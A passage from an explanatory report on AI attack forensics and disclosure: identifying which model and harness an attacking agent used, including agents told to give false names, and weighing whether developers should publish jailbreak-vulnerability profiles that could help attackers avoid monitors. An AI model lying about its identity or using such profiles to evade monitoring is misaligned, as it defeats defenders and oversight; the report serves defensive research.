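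With 15 candidate models, the combined method identified the correct model in 90% to 92% of runs. Most of that accuracy came from agents giving their model's name, which was enough in 84% to 90% of runs. The writing alone was enough in 36% to 54% of runs, compared with about 7% for a random guess.

The writing matters more when the attacker lies. In a smaller test with six models and one task, the researchers told the agents to give a false name. Identification by name fell from 95% to 8%, while identification from the writing fell only from 81% to 77%. Accepting a name only if the system already had samples from that model raised the result for name and writing combined to 79%. But all the false names belonged to models outside the system's samples, so the test doesn't show whether this rule works when an agent falsely names a model in those samples.

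They also identified the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs its commands. Harnesses differ, for example, in how long they let a command run and how they hide passwords. These differences were enough to identify the right harness out of four in 92% of runs. An earlier system, Trace, identified the right model family in 98% of sessions from the commands an agent typed, but it was tested on only seven models and one scenario.

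Knowing which model an attacker used lets a defender track that model's use across attacks and test defences against it. This doesn't identify the attacker, since thousands of people may use the same model and harness.

### Should developers publish detailed profiles?

Customers would gain most if developers published results broken down by category and system prompt. A bank could see whether a model is weak on fraud and, if so, test for that first in its own chatbot. Outside researchers could check the developer's claims and compare versions of the model. Saving responses would also help, because the map that Helm and colleagues use requires saved responses from many other models.

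How much attackers would gain from a profile depends on the kind of detail it contains. Anyone can estimate a model's overall attack success rate with a few dozen random probes, so attackers would gain little from seeing it. Results by category help attackers less than they help customers, because most attackers already know what they want the model to do. Attackers would gain most from learning which method works on which kind of request. When Zymet and colleagues attacked Llama-3-70B, a profile of the model itself worked much better than a profile of another model. An attacker who could look up such a profile would skip thousands of attempts that monitors might have noticed.

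This information can expire quickly. In Franco's tests of three Claude models, which are in effect a published profile, the weakest categories and the success of persuasion changed sharply in a single point release. Expiry makes publication less dangerous, but also less useful to customers, because an old table could mislead them. A profile expires only when the version it describes goes out of use. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so its profile stays useful to attackers for as long as anyone runs it. But keeping that profile secret gives less protection, because attackers can test the model privately as often as they like.

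Defenders also have to decide whether to publish their methods. Pasquini and colleagues write that deception loses value as it becomes public, yet they published their code. They address this with a system that automatically designs and tests new decoys, so that defenders can replace the old ones.

For most models, the best compromise is probably to publish overall and category results at release, along with the test conditions and the judge's error rates. Developers can share the details of successful methods privately with researchers who need to check them, then publish them once a retest shows that the repair works and the vulnerable version is out of service. Permanent secrecy is harder to justify because other developers need to know about weaknesses their own models may share.
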